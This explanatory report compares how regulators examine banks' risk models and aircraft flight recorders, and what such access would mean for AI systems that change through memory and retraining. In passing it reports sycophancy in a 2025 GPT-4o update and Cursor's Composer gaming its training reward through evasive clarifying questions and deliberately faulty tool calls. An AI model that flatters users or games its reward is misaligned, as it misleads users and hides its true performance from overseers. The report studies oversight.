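# Regulators' access to private models and data: precedents from banking, aviation, medicines and online platforms, and their use for adapted AI systems

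## What would a regulator need to see in an AI system that adapts to its users?

Regulatory access is the power of a public authority, or of people it approves, to examine material that a company would otherwise keep private. Bank supervisors, for example, review the statistical models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold. Investigators read the recorders of crashed aircraft, drug inspectors check factory and laboratory records, and under the European Union's Digital Services Act outside researchers can obtain data from large online platforms. Governments are now working out what the equivalent should be for artificial intelligence. This is harder because many recent AI systems keep changing after release, so the system a person uses in December may behave differently from the one the developer tested in spring.

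A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model responds to text. The *base model* is the trained model as its developer releases it, before any user's or customer's data has changed how it behaves. An *adapted deployment* is an AI system in use whose behaviour has changed since release through stored memory, customer-specific training or continued training. The *adapted state* is the stored material that makes an adapted deployment differ from the base model: memories, retrieved files, settings and extra trained weights. People often group all this under "continual learning", but *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, points out that the changes happen on different timescales and need not all involve the weights.

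### Three layers of change

The broadest change affects the weights that all users share. Cursor, which makes a programming editor, retrains its coding model Composer unusually quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people's sessions with the current version and turns the users' reactions into reward signals. Cursor then uses these signals to adjust all the weights, runs the new version against its test suites, and releases it if no result is markedly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

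Other developers update less often, but not always more safely. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. An examiner who asked for "GPT-4o" a week later would have received a different model under the same name. OpenAI also changed the style of GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 without renaming it.

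Training can also serve a single customer. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) describes a service, in private preview since June 2026, that trains models on a company's own documents, conventions and workflows. The customer gets new weights, skills, the logic that orders the agent's steps, and the software around them. All of it stays within what Microsoft calls the customer's compliance boundary (roughly, the systems that the customer's own data and access rules govern). The system tries several models from Microsoft and OpenAI while answering, so it may be hard to tell which model produced an answer. Microsoft reports that successful task completion in its own human resources work rose from 13 to 87 per cent. This is a vendor's chosen example, but if it is even roughly typical, tests of the untuned model are a poor guide to the tuned one. One of the customers Microsoft names, Alaska Airlines,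 has a model that classifies aircraft reports.

MediaPost's *Former Apple, Google Researchers Discover AI's Learning Loop* reports that the startup Trajectory already sells a service that retrains models every week on users' retries, edits and interventions, and that it wants to retrain them hourly. OpenAI, by contrast, is ending self-service fine-tuning, in which customers further train a finished model on a smaller set of examples. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing customers cannot start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027, but models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model. A firm can therefore lose a tuned model it relies on for reasons unrelated to the firm or to any inquiry into what the model did.

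Memory, the narrowest layer, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The system stores text about a user and adds the relevant parts to the model's input when a new request arrives. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the possible sources as past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT uses these to keep revising a broad summary of the user. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that the assistant Claude saves notes by topic during a conversation, and does so by default for individual users. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes one memory shared between the chatbot and Cowork, an agent that carries out tasks, so a remark in conversation can shape a document the agent writes later.

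Such notes may mostly be harmless, but Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, found that with some memory designs, ordinary use made simulated assistants less safe without any attacker. They simulated office assistants for a medical practice and a university registrar, each with about 4,000 interactions, and compared eight memory designs. Every 200 interactions they froze a copy of the memory and tested it with the same 40 requests. They attributed an unsafe answer to memory only if the same model answered safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to something the assistant had retrieved. With designs that searched widely through the past, the rate of such answers rose to roughly 30 to 50 per cent. With a design that favoured recent exchanges, it stayed flat, often between 10 and 20 per cent. The requests came from a pool that had already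 provoked violations in a pilot, so these are not everyday failure rates. But the rate also rose, at a lower level, with requests picked at random.

A system's notes about a user can also become inaccurate without any new information. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes "memory drift", in which the system loses some detail each time it rewrites its summary, and a mild preference can end up recorded as a strong one.

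### Two adapted deployments and who holds what

Two invented cases show what this means for an examiner.

A woman has used a general-purpose assistant since April, with memory on and her mailbox connected. By December, it holds notes on her work, her family, her finances and the tone she prefers. The developer has updated the shared weights several times since April. Her brother complains to a regulator that the assistant has been encouraging her to put her savings into a failing business. The regulator wants to know whether the assistant would encourage anyone to do this, or only her.

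Suppose an insurer runs an agent that reads claims, asks for missing documents and proposes payment or refusal. The insurer built the agent on another company's base model, and every weekend a tuning service retrains it on that week's files, including staff corrections. After eight months, there have been about thirty-five versions. Refusals have risen since the summer, and the regulator wants to know why. Some real products are also built on another company's model. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot.

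| What an examiner might want | The eight-month assistant | The insurer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer holds them | The base model's maker holds the original; the insurer or the tuning service holds the retrained versions |
| Adapted state | The developer stores it; the user can see and edit part of it | The insurer, within its own cloud environment |
| Logs of conversations and actions | The developer; the user sees her chats until she deletes them | The insurer, possibly also its cloud provider |
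| Change history | The developer, for as long as it keeps one | The insurer, if it saved each weekly version and the data behind it |
| Internal test results | The developer has them for the base model, and probably none for this user's memories | The maker has them for the base model; the insurer or the tuning service has any for the weekly versions |
| A chance to run tests on the live instance | The developer can give it, and so can the user through her account | The insurer, with the tuning service's help |

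The change history is the record most easily lost. The memory summary that ChatGPT users can open is incomplete by design, and the sources listed under an answer may omit factors that shaped it. When a user deletes a saved memory, OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days. Deleting a Claude conversation does not delete the notes drawn from it, so a note can remain after the conversation that would explain it is gone. On company accounts, Anthropic does not log members' edits to their own memories. The account's owners cannot view those memories, although standard exports of conversation history include them.

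Developers who build agents get a better record. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes memory stores in which every change creates a fixed version that shows who changed what and when. The customer can blank out the content of an old version, for instance to remove personal data, and keep the entry. But Anthropic may delete past versions after 30 days, so if the insurer did not export the versions from May, the record of the agent's memory in that month may be gone by December.

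### Reading records, running tests, questioning staff

An examiner can learn from records what a system did, but may not be able to tell why. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, all dating from the period before its collapse. Violations accumulated month after month both for the agent, whose memory was growing, and for a copy with no memory, because the emails had become more numerous and more sensitive. A regulator with only the agent's log could easily have blamed the growing memory. The insurer's refusals may likewise have risen because the agent changed or because the claims did.

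A test shows what the system would do in a case the examiner chooses, and lets the examiner change one thing at a time. The system itself must stay the same during the test. An assistant with memory on may store the examiner's questions and so change, which is why Al-Tawaha and colleagues used read-only copies. ChatGPT already offers something close to this in its temporary chats, which can draw on existing memories without creating or updating any. A user can also open one without personalisation, for comparison. That would help settle the brother's complaint, but it works only from inside the woman's account and only on the memory as it stands today. For the insurer's agent, the examiner would need the saved weights from the week in question and the files and settings the agent used then.

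Logs and test scores leave out some facts about how a system was trained. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward calculation did not penalise it for code it had not written. Someone reading the logs might have taken each question for ordinary prudence. In another episode, Cursor had discarded training examples with faulty tool calls (requests to open a file or run a command), and Composer learned to make faulty calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor's engineers found the causes and corrected the training, so an outsider would have done best to ask them what they had rewarded, what they had discarded, and what they changed when they noticed the problems.

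### Five questions for any regime of access

People look to older industries because officials there have long overseen firms that understand their own complicated and dangerous products better than the state does. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills sees the same conditions in AI and recommends *supervision*, meaning oversight by officials who have standing rights to information and discretion over what to examine. This approach began in banking, and Wills also finds it in aviation, nuclear power, food and drug safety, and environmental protection.

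Even when two industries are alike, a rule that works in one may not work in the other, so each feature of their regulation has to be compared separately. A drug inspector can learn about a batch from a few tablets because the manufacturer intends all of them to be alike. Two assistants built on the same base model may differ as much as their users do, so sampling may not carry over. The inspector's right to enter the factory might still carry over, because it does not depend on the tablets being alike. Five questions distinguish the features.

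1. What triggers access? It may be a date in the calendar, an application for approval, an accident, or an official's own decision. A power that begins with a complaint may begin after the relevant memories have gone.
2. What must the company hand over? The answer could be a summary, the documents behind it or the working system. For the insurer, "the model" might mean this week's weights or all thirty-five sets.
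3. Where does the examination take place? Officials may work at the company, take copies to their own offices, or use a controlled computer system from which nobody can remove data.
4. What may the people who see the material do with it? Some may use it to punish, publish it or pass it to a court, and others may use it for one purpose only. In the assistant's case much of it is one woman's private life, and she is not the company under examination.
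5. What happens if the company refuses? It may face a fine, a court order, the loss of a licence, or nothing much. The insurer could also be willing and still unable to comply, if the weights sit with a model maker over which the insurance regulator has no authority.

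## How do bank supervisors review banks' own risk models?

An *internal model* is a bank's own statistical model for calculating how much capital it must hold, and the bank needs its supervisor's permission to use it. Capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors do.

### Why banks gain from optimistic estimates

For a loan to a company, the bank's model mainly estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year and the share of the loan that the bank would then lose. A formula in the Basel rules, which banking authorities agree internationally, turns these estimates into a *risk weight*. The bank multiplies the loan by the risk weight to get its *risk-weighted assets*, and must hold capital of at least 8 per cent of that figure.

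Suppose a bank lends companies €1 billion for two and a half years and would lose 45 per cent of any loan that defaulted. If its model estimates the probability of default at 1 per cent, the formula gives a risk weight of about 92 per cent, and the bank needs about €74 million of capital. If the estimate is 0.5 per cent, the risk weight falls to about 70 per cent and the capital to about €56 million. The lower estimate frees €18 million for more lending or dividends, even though the loans are the same.

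Outsiders cannot easily tell which estimate is right. Tarullo, a Harvard law professor who sat on the Federal Reserve's board after the 2008 crisis, compares bank regulation with pollution control in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* An environmental agency can measure what a plant puts into the air, but nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure directly, so regulators limit it through substitutes such as capital. Replacing internal models with fixed risk weights would not end the gaming, because banks adjust to fixed weights too. Tarullo gives the example of the original Basel rules, which set a risk weight of zero for credit lines of up to a year and 50 per cent for longer ones. Banks then offered a great many lines that ran for just under a year.

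### From application to capital add-on

In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks. The ECB's *Guide to internal models* (2025) explains that it must allow a bank to use an internal model if the bank meets the conditions in EU law. The bank applies with a description of the model, the data behind it and the results of checks by staff who did not build it. The bank also needs approval for any material changes it makes later.

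Documents alone are not enough, so supervisors also carry out an *on-site investigation*, in which they question staff and test records, code or data at the bank or through its systems. The ECB tells the bank what the team will examine and asks for material in advance. The examiners then interview the people who built the model and those who checked it, follow individual loans through the bank's systems, sample records, and may ask the bank to run the model under hypothetical conditions. The bank can comment on the draft report. The ECB plans to publish a revised guide to these investigations by the end of 2026.

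Each defect becomes a "finding", which the ECB grades from F1 (low impact) to F4 (very high). Depending on the defect, the ECB may issue a recommendation, which has no legal force, or an obligation, which is legally binding, according to its *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021). If the bank misses the deadline for an obligation, the ECB may revoke the bank's permission to use the model. The ECB can also impose a limitation, which might bar the model from certain portfolios or raise the capital figure it produces (a capital add-on).

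A limitation takes effect at once, while fixing the model may take a year or more. The limitation usually stays in place until the ECB confirms in writing that the bank has met the linked obligations. Until then the bank holds extra capital, so delay costs it money, and the supervisor can act without first proving exactly how wrong the model is.

### The ECB's review of 65 banks

The ECB began its review of banks' internal models in 2016 because models at different banks seemed to give different capital requirements for similar risks. The review was the largest project the ECB's supervisors had undertaken, with 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. It covered nearly every large bank that used internal models, but for credit risk it examined only the most important models.

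The teams recorded more than 5,800 findings, about 30 per cent of them in the two most serious grades. The ECB attributes some to past differences in how national authorities read the rules, and some to rules that had been unclear. The investigations confirmed that banks could keep using internal models, although many of the models needed corrections.

Loss estimates caused the most problems. For loans to households and small firms, examiners made at least one serious finding about the probability of default in 67 per cent of investigations, and about the share of a loan lost after default in 95 per cent of the investigations that looked at it. Large companies and other banks seldom default, so a bank has few cases of its own from which to estimate losses on them. Some banks struggled to find representative data and based their estimates on something other than actual losses. With too little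 evidence to check these models, the ECB imposed more limitations, including an added margin. EU law has since withdrawn banks' permission to use their own estimates of losses after default for other banks and large companies, as the ECB (2025) notes in its answers to questions about the revised guide.

The review led to 253 supervisory decisions, issued or in preparation, and 74 per cent of them contained at least one limitation. The limitations and the model changes that the ECB approved together added about €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets, or 12 per cent of the total for the models examined. At the minimum capital requirement of 8 per cent, that corresponds to about €22 billion of capital. The banks' ratio of highest-quality capital to risk-weighted assets fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points.

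These are the ECB's own estimates of its project's effect, and higher requirements do not prove that the new figures are more accurate. Still, almost all the large banks had been using approved models, and closer review changed the figures substantially. The process was slow, though, compared with how quickly some AI models change. Cursor retrains its coding model within hours, whereas the ECB published its report in April 2021, five years after the project began, and gave banks more than a year to meet most of the obligations.

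### Counting the bad days

Supervisors have an objective test for the models that banks use to estimate risk on the securities and other positions they trade. Each day the bank estimates its *value at risk*, the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. *Backtesting* compares these estimates with the actual results. A year has about 250 trading days, so with a correct model the loss should be larger than the estimate on about 2.5 days a year. These days are called exceptions.

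The Basel rules sort the results into three zones. In the older version, which US rules still follow, a bank's capital requirement is normally its average ten-day value at risk multiplied by at least three, and exceptions raise the multiplier. The last column shows the requirement for a bank whose average is €30 million.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
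| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | €90 million |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.4 | €102 million |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | €109.5 million |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | €115.5 million |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | €120 million |

In the yellow zone, the bank can try to show that something other than the model caused the exceptions. In the red zone, the supervisor presumes the model is at fault and can withdraw permission to use it. The newer Basel standard uses a different measure of loss and lower multipliers but keeps the same three zones.

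The boundaries are a compromise between two errors, penalising a correct model and passing one that understates risk. If exceptions on different days are independent, a correct model still has an 11 per cent chance of producing five or more in a year, so the supervisor will sometimes penalise a good model. A correct model would produce ten or more only about once in 4,000 years. The test is weak at catching models that understate risk. If losses exceed a model's estimate on 2 per cent of days instead of 1, the model will still land in the green zone about 44 per cent of the time.

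Even with 250 observations and losses that can be measured in euros, a year of backtesting often misses a model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should. Backtesting works less well for loans, because defaults are rarer than bad days on the market and take much longer to show up. Banks also make mistakes in running the test. Backtesting was among the topics on which the ECB's examiners made the most findings about market risk models.

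### Running every model on the same portfolio

Supervisors can compare banks' models without waiting for losses. In *benchmarking*, an authority writes a list of invented holdings, such as particular shares, bonds and options, and every bank runs its own model on it. Because the holdings are identical, any differences in the results come from the models or from how the banks use them. For loans, authorities can compare several banks' estimates for the same borrower. The European Banking Authority organises such exercises every year, and national supervisors and the ECB then ask banks with outlying results to explain them.

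In 2013 the Basel Committee, which writes the Basel rules, published *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book*, an exercise in which 32 large banks assessed the same borrowers. Differences between the banks' models could move a capital ratio of 10 per cent to as low as 8 or as high as 12, although most banks were within 1 percentage point of 10.

Benchmarking shows which banks are unusual, but an unusual bank isn't necessarily wrong, because it may have better data or the others may share a mistake. EU law takes this into account. Supervisors must investigate large differences, but should demand a correction only if a bank's approach clearly understates its capital needs for reasons other than real differences in risk. They must also avoid pushing banks towards one preferred method or encouraging herd behaviour. If every bank used the same model, one error could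 weaken them all, and benchmarking would find no outliers.

### Do banks shade their estimates?

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, uses supervisory data on German loans to test whether banks' incentive to be optimistic affects their risk estimates. German banks began moving to internal models in stages in 2007, so for a time the same bank had some loans under a model and others under fixed risk weights. The researchers could therefore compare the two groups under the same economic conditions.

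They found that the estimates used for regulation understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans assessed with the models had lower risk weights than other loans but defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk and had not simply misjudged the borrowers, perhaps because of the financial crisis. The understatement was larger at banks that had more to gain from it.

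In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared banks' risk estimates for large US loans that several banks had made jointly. These banks lend to the same borrower on the same terms, so their estimates of its probability of default should be close. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. Across a portfolio, the gap could reach 1 percentage point, enough to raise a bank's capital ratio by as much as a third. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged.

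Neither study can show what anyone at a bank intended, and banks with little capital may also lack good analysts. But together the studies suggest that simple error is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because random errors would not favour the bank so regularly. Both studies relied on confidential records that authorities had collected from many banks. An investigator with access to only one bank would have had little to compare its estimates with.

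### What the rules say in 2026

The ECB revised its guide to internal models in July 2025 and added a section on machine learning, in which a model finds patterns in data instead of following a formula its designers chose. The section covers governance, data, mathematical methods, explainability and use. According to Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*, a smaller revision in June 2026 kept this section, including its criteria on explainability and on whether a model's complexity is justified. Banks therefore need a reason to use a more complicated method. The ECB is also urging banks to simplify their collections of models and use less sophisticated approaches for some portfolios.

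The guide creates no new legal obligations for banks, as the ECB (2026) stressed when it announced the latest revision. But the guide interprets laws that do bind banks, and those laws give the ECB its power to refuse permission.

US supervisors have moved further from detailed expectations. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, a 2011 letter that had guided how banks managed their models. The new letter, SR 26-2, contains the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It still recommends checking a model before its first use, comparing its output with real outcomes (for example, by backtesting), and having independent experts challenge it. However, it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing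 from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving", but it covers other machine learning. A US bank that scores loan applications with a neural network therefore has guidance on how to validate it. If a bank uses an agent to negotiate repayments, it has only a general reminder to choose suitable controls. The ECB's section on machine learning does not cover such agents either, since it concerns models that calculate capital.

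In its guidance, the Federal Reserve recognises that a vendor may not give a bank its code, data or methods, but still expects a bank that follows sound practice to learn how the product works, monitor it and compare its results with real outcomes. This would help the insurer from the earlier example, whose claims agent runs on another company's base model, because an insurer could do the monitoring and comparison without seeing the base model's weights.

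### Should governments supervise AI developers in the same way?

Wills would begin with a law that forbids certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports on the developer's activities, safety measures and test results. They could also ask for more information, observe internal meetings, delay a release and, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Wills points out that this would let them learn about systems that a company uses internally and has not announced. Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only where no other approach can meet the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could succeed.

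*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills's work, is mainly about how closely officials should follow each firm. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest US bank groups. Big banks send daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and the teams spend most of their time reading them. They also meet the bank's staff regularly and ask how they became comfortable with a decision. A similar team supervising an AI developer might want the model's written reasoning, logs of its output with customers' identities removed, and versions of the model without the usual safeguards. It might need the weights or the training data for some questions.

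The essay gives several reasons for copying bank supervision. Companies can game a fixed report more easily than they can mislead an official who can ask for anything. AI systems are hard to understand, and their risks may grow between scheduled examinations, particularly when developers use new models internally to do AI research. The essay counts only three to six US companies at the frontier, which would limit the cost, and fees from those companies could pay for the teams of officials, as often happens in finance.

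A more serious objection is *regulatory capture*, in which officials come to favour the firms they oversee over the public. They may hope for a better-paid job at one of those firms, or absorb the outlook of people they meet every day. The essay accepts that close supervision makes this worse, since officials have a lot of discretion and use much of it in private. Its remedies, taken from Wills, include moving supervisors to another company at least every five years, making them wait several years before they can work for a firm they supervised, and examining the same issue at several companies at once.

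Tarullo doubts that hopes of a bank job explain much. Banks have reason to hire rigorous people, and some research suggests that they recruit supervisors for their knowledge of the rules, not as a reward for leniency. He instead points to the list of priorities that senior officials give their examiners. Examiners are safe if they work through the list, but if they neglect it to pursue an odd new problem, they risk a reprimand now to prevent a failure that will probably never happen. The list also grows, which leaves less time for unexpected problems. Rotating staff would not fix this, because the next examiner would inherit the same list.

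The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows how much a supervisor can miss even with access. The bank had quadrupled in size within a few years, and 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured. It held many long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, but its reported capital stayed well above the minimum because the rules did not count those losses. When the bank's own models for liquidity and interest-rate risk gave bad results, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of changing its business. Its supervisors did not respond quickly or firmly. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

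Tarullo reports that the supervisors had paid close attention to how the bank managed its liquidity and too little to how much liquidity it had. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* proposes an approach that could have a similar weakness. It would have AI supervisors begin with a developer's risk management process and look deeper when something seems wrong. If the process looks well run, they may never look deeper. They would do better to run some tests of their own from the start, wherever possible.

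Discretion also makes supervision easy to weaken. Conti-Brown and Vanatta, in *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, treat the choice between clear rules and official judgement as central to how governments oversee finance. A government that wants looser rules normally has to change them in public, but agency leaders can tell examiners to be less strict without changing any rules. Banks will complain if supervision is too strict, but the public usually cannot see when it is too lax. The Federal Reserve's recent changes have been visible. It decided in 2025 to cut its supervision staff by 30 per cent, and since April 2026 its examiners have needed specific approval before comparing a practice across several banks. But Tarullo notes that outsiders cannot tell whether the new priorities have reduced checks on internal models.

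Wills answers that careful design and good recruitment can limit these risks. That hope is reasonable but unproven, since US banking agencies have had a long time to improve both, and Tarullo finds many of the same criticisms in the reviews that followed 2008 and 2023. Tarullo still sees value in supervision. The public record is biased because failures attract investigations while successes usually stay secret, and broader studies suggest that supervision has made banks safer. Without it, all banks would face much higher capital requirements. Of the possible reforms, Tarullo sees the most promise in an AI system that reads all the supervisory material and flags problems, with examiners required to record what they did about each one.

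The essay's most important concession is that AI has no agreed measure of safety equivalent to banking's measures of risk, such as value at risk. The essay takes this as a further reason to prefer flexible supervision over rules, since nobody yet knows what the rules should require. That is partly right, but the lack of a measure also makes supervision harder. Much of what the ECB's examiners found depended on comparing estimates with defaults and losses that had already happened, and the capital add-on works because banks and supervisors both accept a number that it can raise.

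### What would work for an adapted AI system?

Backtesting is the part of bank supervision that fits adapted AI least well. The insurer retrains its claims agent every weekend, so each version handles about five days of work. With a 99 per cent estimate, the expected number of exceptions over five days is 0.05, too few to judge a version by. A supervisor could instead test the weekly procedure over a whole year, much as a bank's daily estimates may come from a model whose data change. That would require a daily measure of the agent's losses that everyone accepted. Refusals that the insurer later reverses might provide one, but many people never appeal, and those who do may wait months. In the case of the woman whose assistant encouraged her to invest in a failing business, it is hard even to say what the assistant should have predicted.

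Common test portfolios are more promising. An insurance supervisor could invent several hundred claims and have the insurer run them through every saved weekly version of its agent. Because the claims stay the same, a sudden rise in refusals between two versions would point to that week's retraining rather than a change in customers' claims. Running the same claims through other insurers' agents would show whose agent was unusual. For assistants with memory, the supervisor could invent a user with months of conversations, load that history into several developers' products and compare their advice. This would test how each product forms and uses memories without opening any real person's account, although it would not establish what happened in the woman's case.

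To limit gaming, the supervisor would have to replace the test files regularly and keep some back, because a bank can study a test portfolio and a developer can train on one. The agent would also have to run from a frozen copy. If several companies had built on the same base model, agreement between their agents would be weak evidence that the agents were right.

Standing teams would suit the few companies that make the leading base models. A team could ask the developer every month what it had rewarded in training and what it had discarded. But such teams could not follow every insurer, hospital and bank that adapts one of those models. The Federal Reserve has never been able to give thousands of smaller banks the attention it gives the largest eight, and Tarullo considers the number of staff this would require unrealistic. For organizations that adapt AI models, officials would have to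 rely more on common tests and choose a few to examine more closely.

If they found a problem, they could impose a limitation like the ECB's, even without a capital requirement to raise. The insurance supervisor might let the agent go on approving claims but require a person to decide every refusal until the insurer had explained the increase. The insurer would have to pay for the extra staff, which would give it a reason to find the cause quickly.

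## Who may read flight recorders, and for what purpose?

Aviation's most revealing records concern what individual pilots said and did, and who may read them depends on whether something has gone wrong, whereas a bank's supervisors can ask for its records on any working day. *Flight recorders* are the flight data recorder, which logs measurements such as speed and altitude, and the cockpit voice recorder, which logs sound. After an accident, official investigators take both. Many airlines also analyse data from ordinary flights to look for dangers before they cause an accident. The two practices have different readers, and different rules limit what those readers may do. People often confuse them, partly because an airline may use the compulsory data recorder for its routine analysis too.

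### What investigators take after an accident

US airliners must carry a data recorder, which keeps at least the last 25 hours of flight, and a voice recorder. The voice recorder held 30 minutes of sound when it was introduced in 1966, and US rules have for years required two hours. Its microphone usually sits above and between the pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, explains in *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) that the microphone picks up engine noise, stall warnings and the clicks of switches as well as conversation and radio calls. Investigators can use these sounds to work out engine speed or when a system failed.

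The voice recorder runs while the aircraft has power. A crash tends to cut the power, which preserves the last stretch of sound. After a less serious incident, the recorder keeps recording over old sound until someone switches it off.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigates US aviation accidents but does not regulate airlines. It often collects the voice recorder and reads it in its own laboratory, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may then obtain the data from the NTSB. If the NTSB does not take part, the FAA can form its own team and take possession of the recorder. The authorities' custody is temporary, and the FAA afterwards returns the recorder to its owner, or to the insurer if a crash has damaged it.

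The NTSB cannot keep experts on every aircraft and engine, so it uses a *party system*. It invites organisations to join the investigation if their staff, products or operations played a part in the accident and their technical experts can help. These usually include the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, and the FAA takes part by right. Lawyers and insurers may not represent a party. The parties' experts help to establish the facts. Some, for example, listen to the voice recording with NTSB staff and help to write the transcript. The parties may also propose conclusions, but the NTSB alone decides on the probable cause.

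This arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because the manufacturer knows the most about the aircraft but may also face lawsuits over it. The NTSB accepts this to get the manufacturer's knowledge, and tries to limit the conflict by requiring each party to sign an agreement.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a nearly new Boeing 737-9, as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Eight people had minor injuries, and the pilots returned safely to Portland.

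According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the flight data recorder held about 68 hours of data, including the whole accident flight. Investigators also had data on the accident flight and the eight before it from a quick access recorder, a device that airlines install for their own analysis and that US rules do not require. Boeing's engineers used this second recorder's measurements to estimate the forces on the door plug, as part of working out how the plug could have gradually moved upwards on earlier flights without coming off.

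The recorders captured the failure in detail, but they didn't explain why the four bolts that should have held the plug down were missing. Months earlier, Boeing's staff had opened the plug in the factory to allow repairs to nearby rivets, and nobody had created the removal record that Boeing's procedures required. Without that record, nothing prompted an inspection when someone closed the plug again. The workers experienced in opening such plugs were off duty at the time, and none said they knew who had done it. A Boeing photograph showed the plug closed with its fastenings missing.

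The cockpit recording of the blowout was lost. Alaska Airlines told crews in its manual to pull the recorder's circuit breaker as soon as possible after an accident, but the crew did not, and maintenance staff reached the aircraft too late. The plug blew out at 17:12, and the surviving sound begins at 18:31, more than an hour after the landing. Cutting the power by about 19:10 would have saved the recording of the blowout.

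The captain and a flight attendant had repeatedly failed to reach each other over the aircraft's interphone. Without the recording, the NTSB could not tell whether the noise was the only cause, so it could not determine whether the crew needed better equipment, procedures or training.

The NTSB had been complaining about such losses for more than twenty years. In 2002 it asked the FAA to make airlines switch off the voice recorder after any event they must report, but the FAA issued only advice the next year. In February 2023 two aircraft nearly collided at a runway in Austin, Texas. Both kept operating afterwards, which overwrote their recordings. By June 2025 the NTSB had counted more than 20 investigations since October 2018 that were harmed by overwriting.

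After the Portland accident, Alaska Airlines made dispatchers and maintenance controllers also responsible for saving the recording, so that saving it no longer depends on pilots who have just dealt with an emergency. The NTSB wants the FAA to require something similar of every operator. In July 2026 the FAA recommended such a measure in *Data Preservation for Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR)* (2026), but the recommendation is not binding.

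### Why 25 hours?

A longer recording gives people more time to realise that they should save it. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco mistook a taxiway for the runway, descended to about 100 feet and passed over two other aircraft before climbing away. Nobody was hurt and the aircraft went on flying, so the recorder overwrote the approach before Air Canada's managers understood how serious it had been. The next year the NTSB asked for recorders that keep 25 hours.

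European rules already require cockpit voice recorders to keep 25 hours of sound on aircraft built since the start of 2021 that weigh more than 27 tonnes at take-off. The US Congress required the same duration for airliners in 2024, and the FAA issued its final rule on 2 February 2026. The FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice from August 2026, gives the dates now in force.

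| Aircraft | When a 25-hour voice recorder becomes compulsory |
|---|---|
| New aircraft used by airlines, or airliner types with 30 or more seats | If built on or after 16 May 2025 |
| Other new aircraft of 27 tonnes or more, with up to 29 seats | If built on or after 2 February 2027 |
| Other new, lighter aircraft that must carry a voice recorder | If built on or after 2 February 2029 |
| Existing aircraft used by airlines, or airliner types with 30 or more seats | By 16 May 2030 |

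Most US airliners may therefore fly with two-hour recorders for several more years, partly because replacing them is expensive. The FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder adds at most about $5,200 to the equipment cost of a new aircraft. Replacing the recorders on all 23,273 existing aircraft that carry one would cost about $580 million, or $25,000 each, for equipment alone. The law requires replacement only on airliners, so the total should be lower.

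Even 25 hours of recording may not always be enough. The NTSB learned of the San Francisco incident 46 hours after it happened. The recorder runs only when the aircraft has power, so 25 hours of sound can cover more than a day, but a busy aircraft might still have recorded over the approach by then.

### Boeing talks to the press

In June 2024, during the investigation, a Boeing executive gave journalists information about the accident that the NTSB had not released and suggested what might have caused it. Boeing had signed a party agreement that forbade both. Boeing also described the investigation as a search for the person who worked on the plug, whereas the NTSB was looking for the probable cause and does not assign blame.

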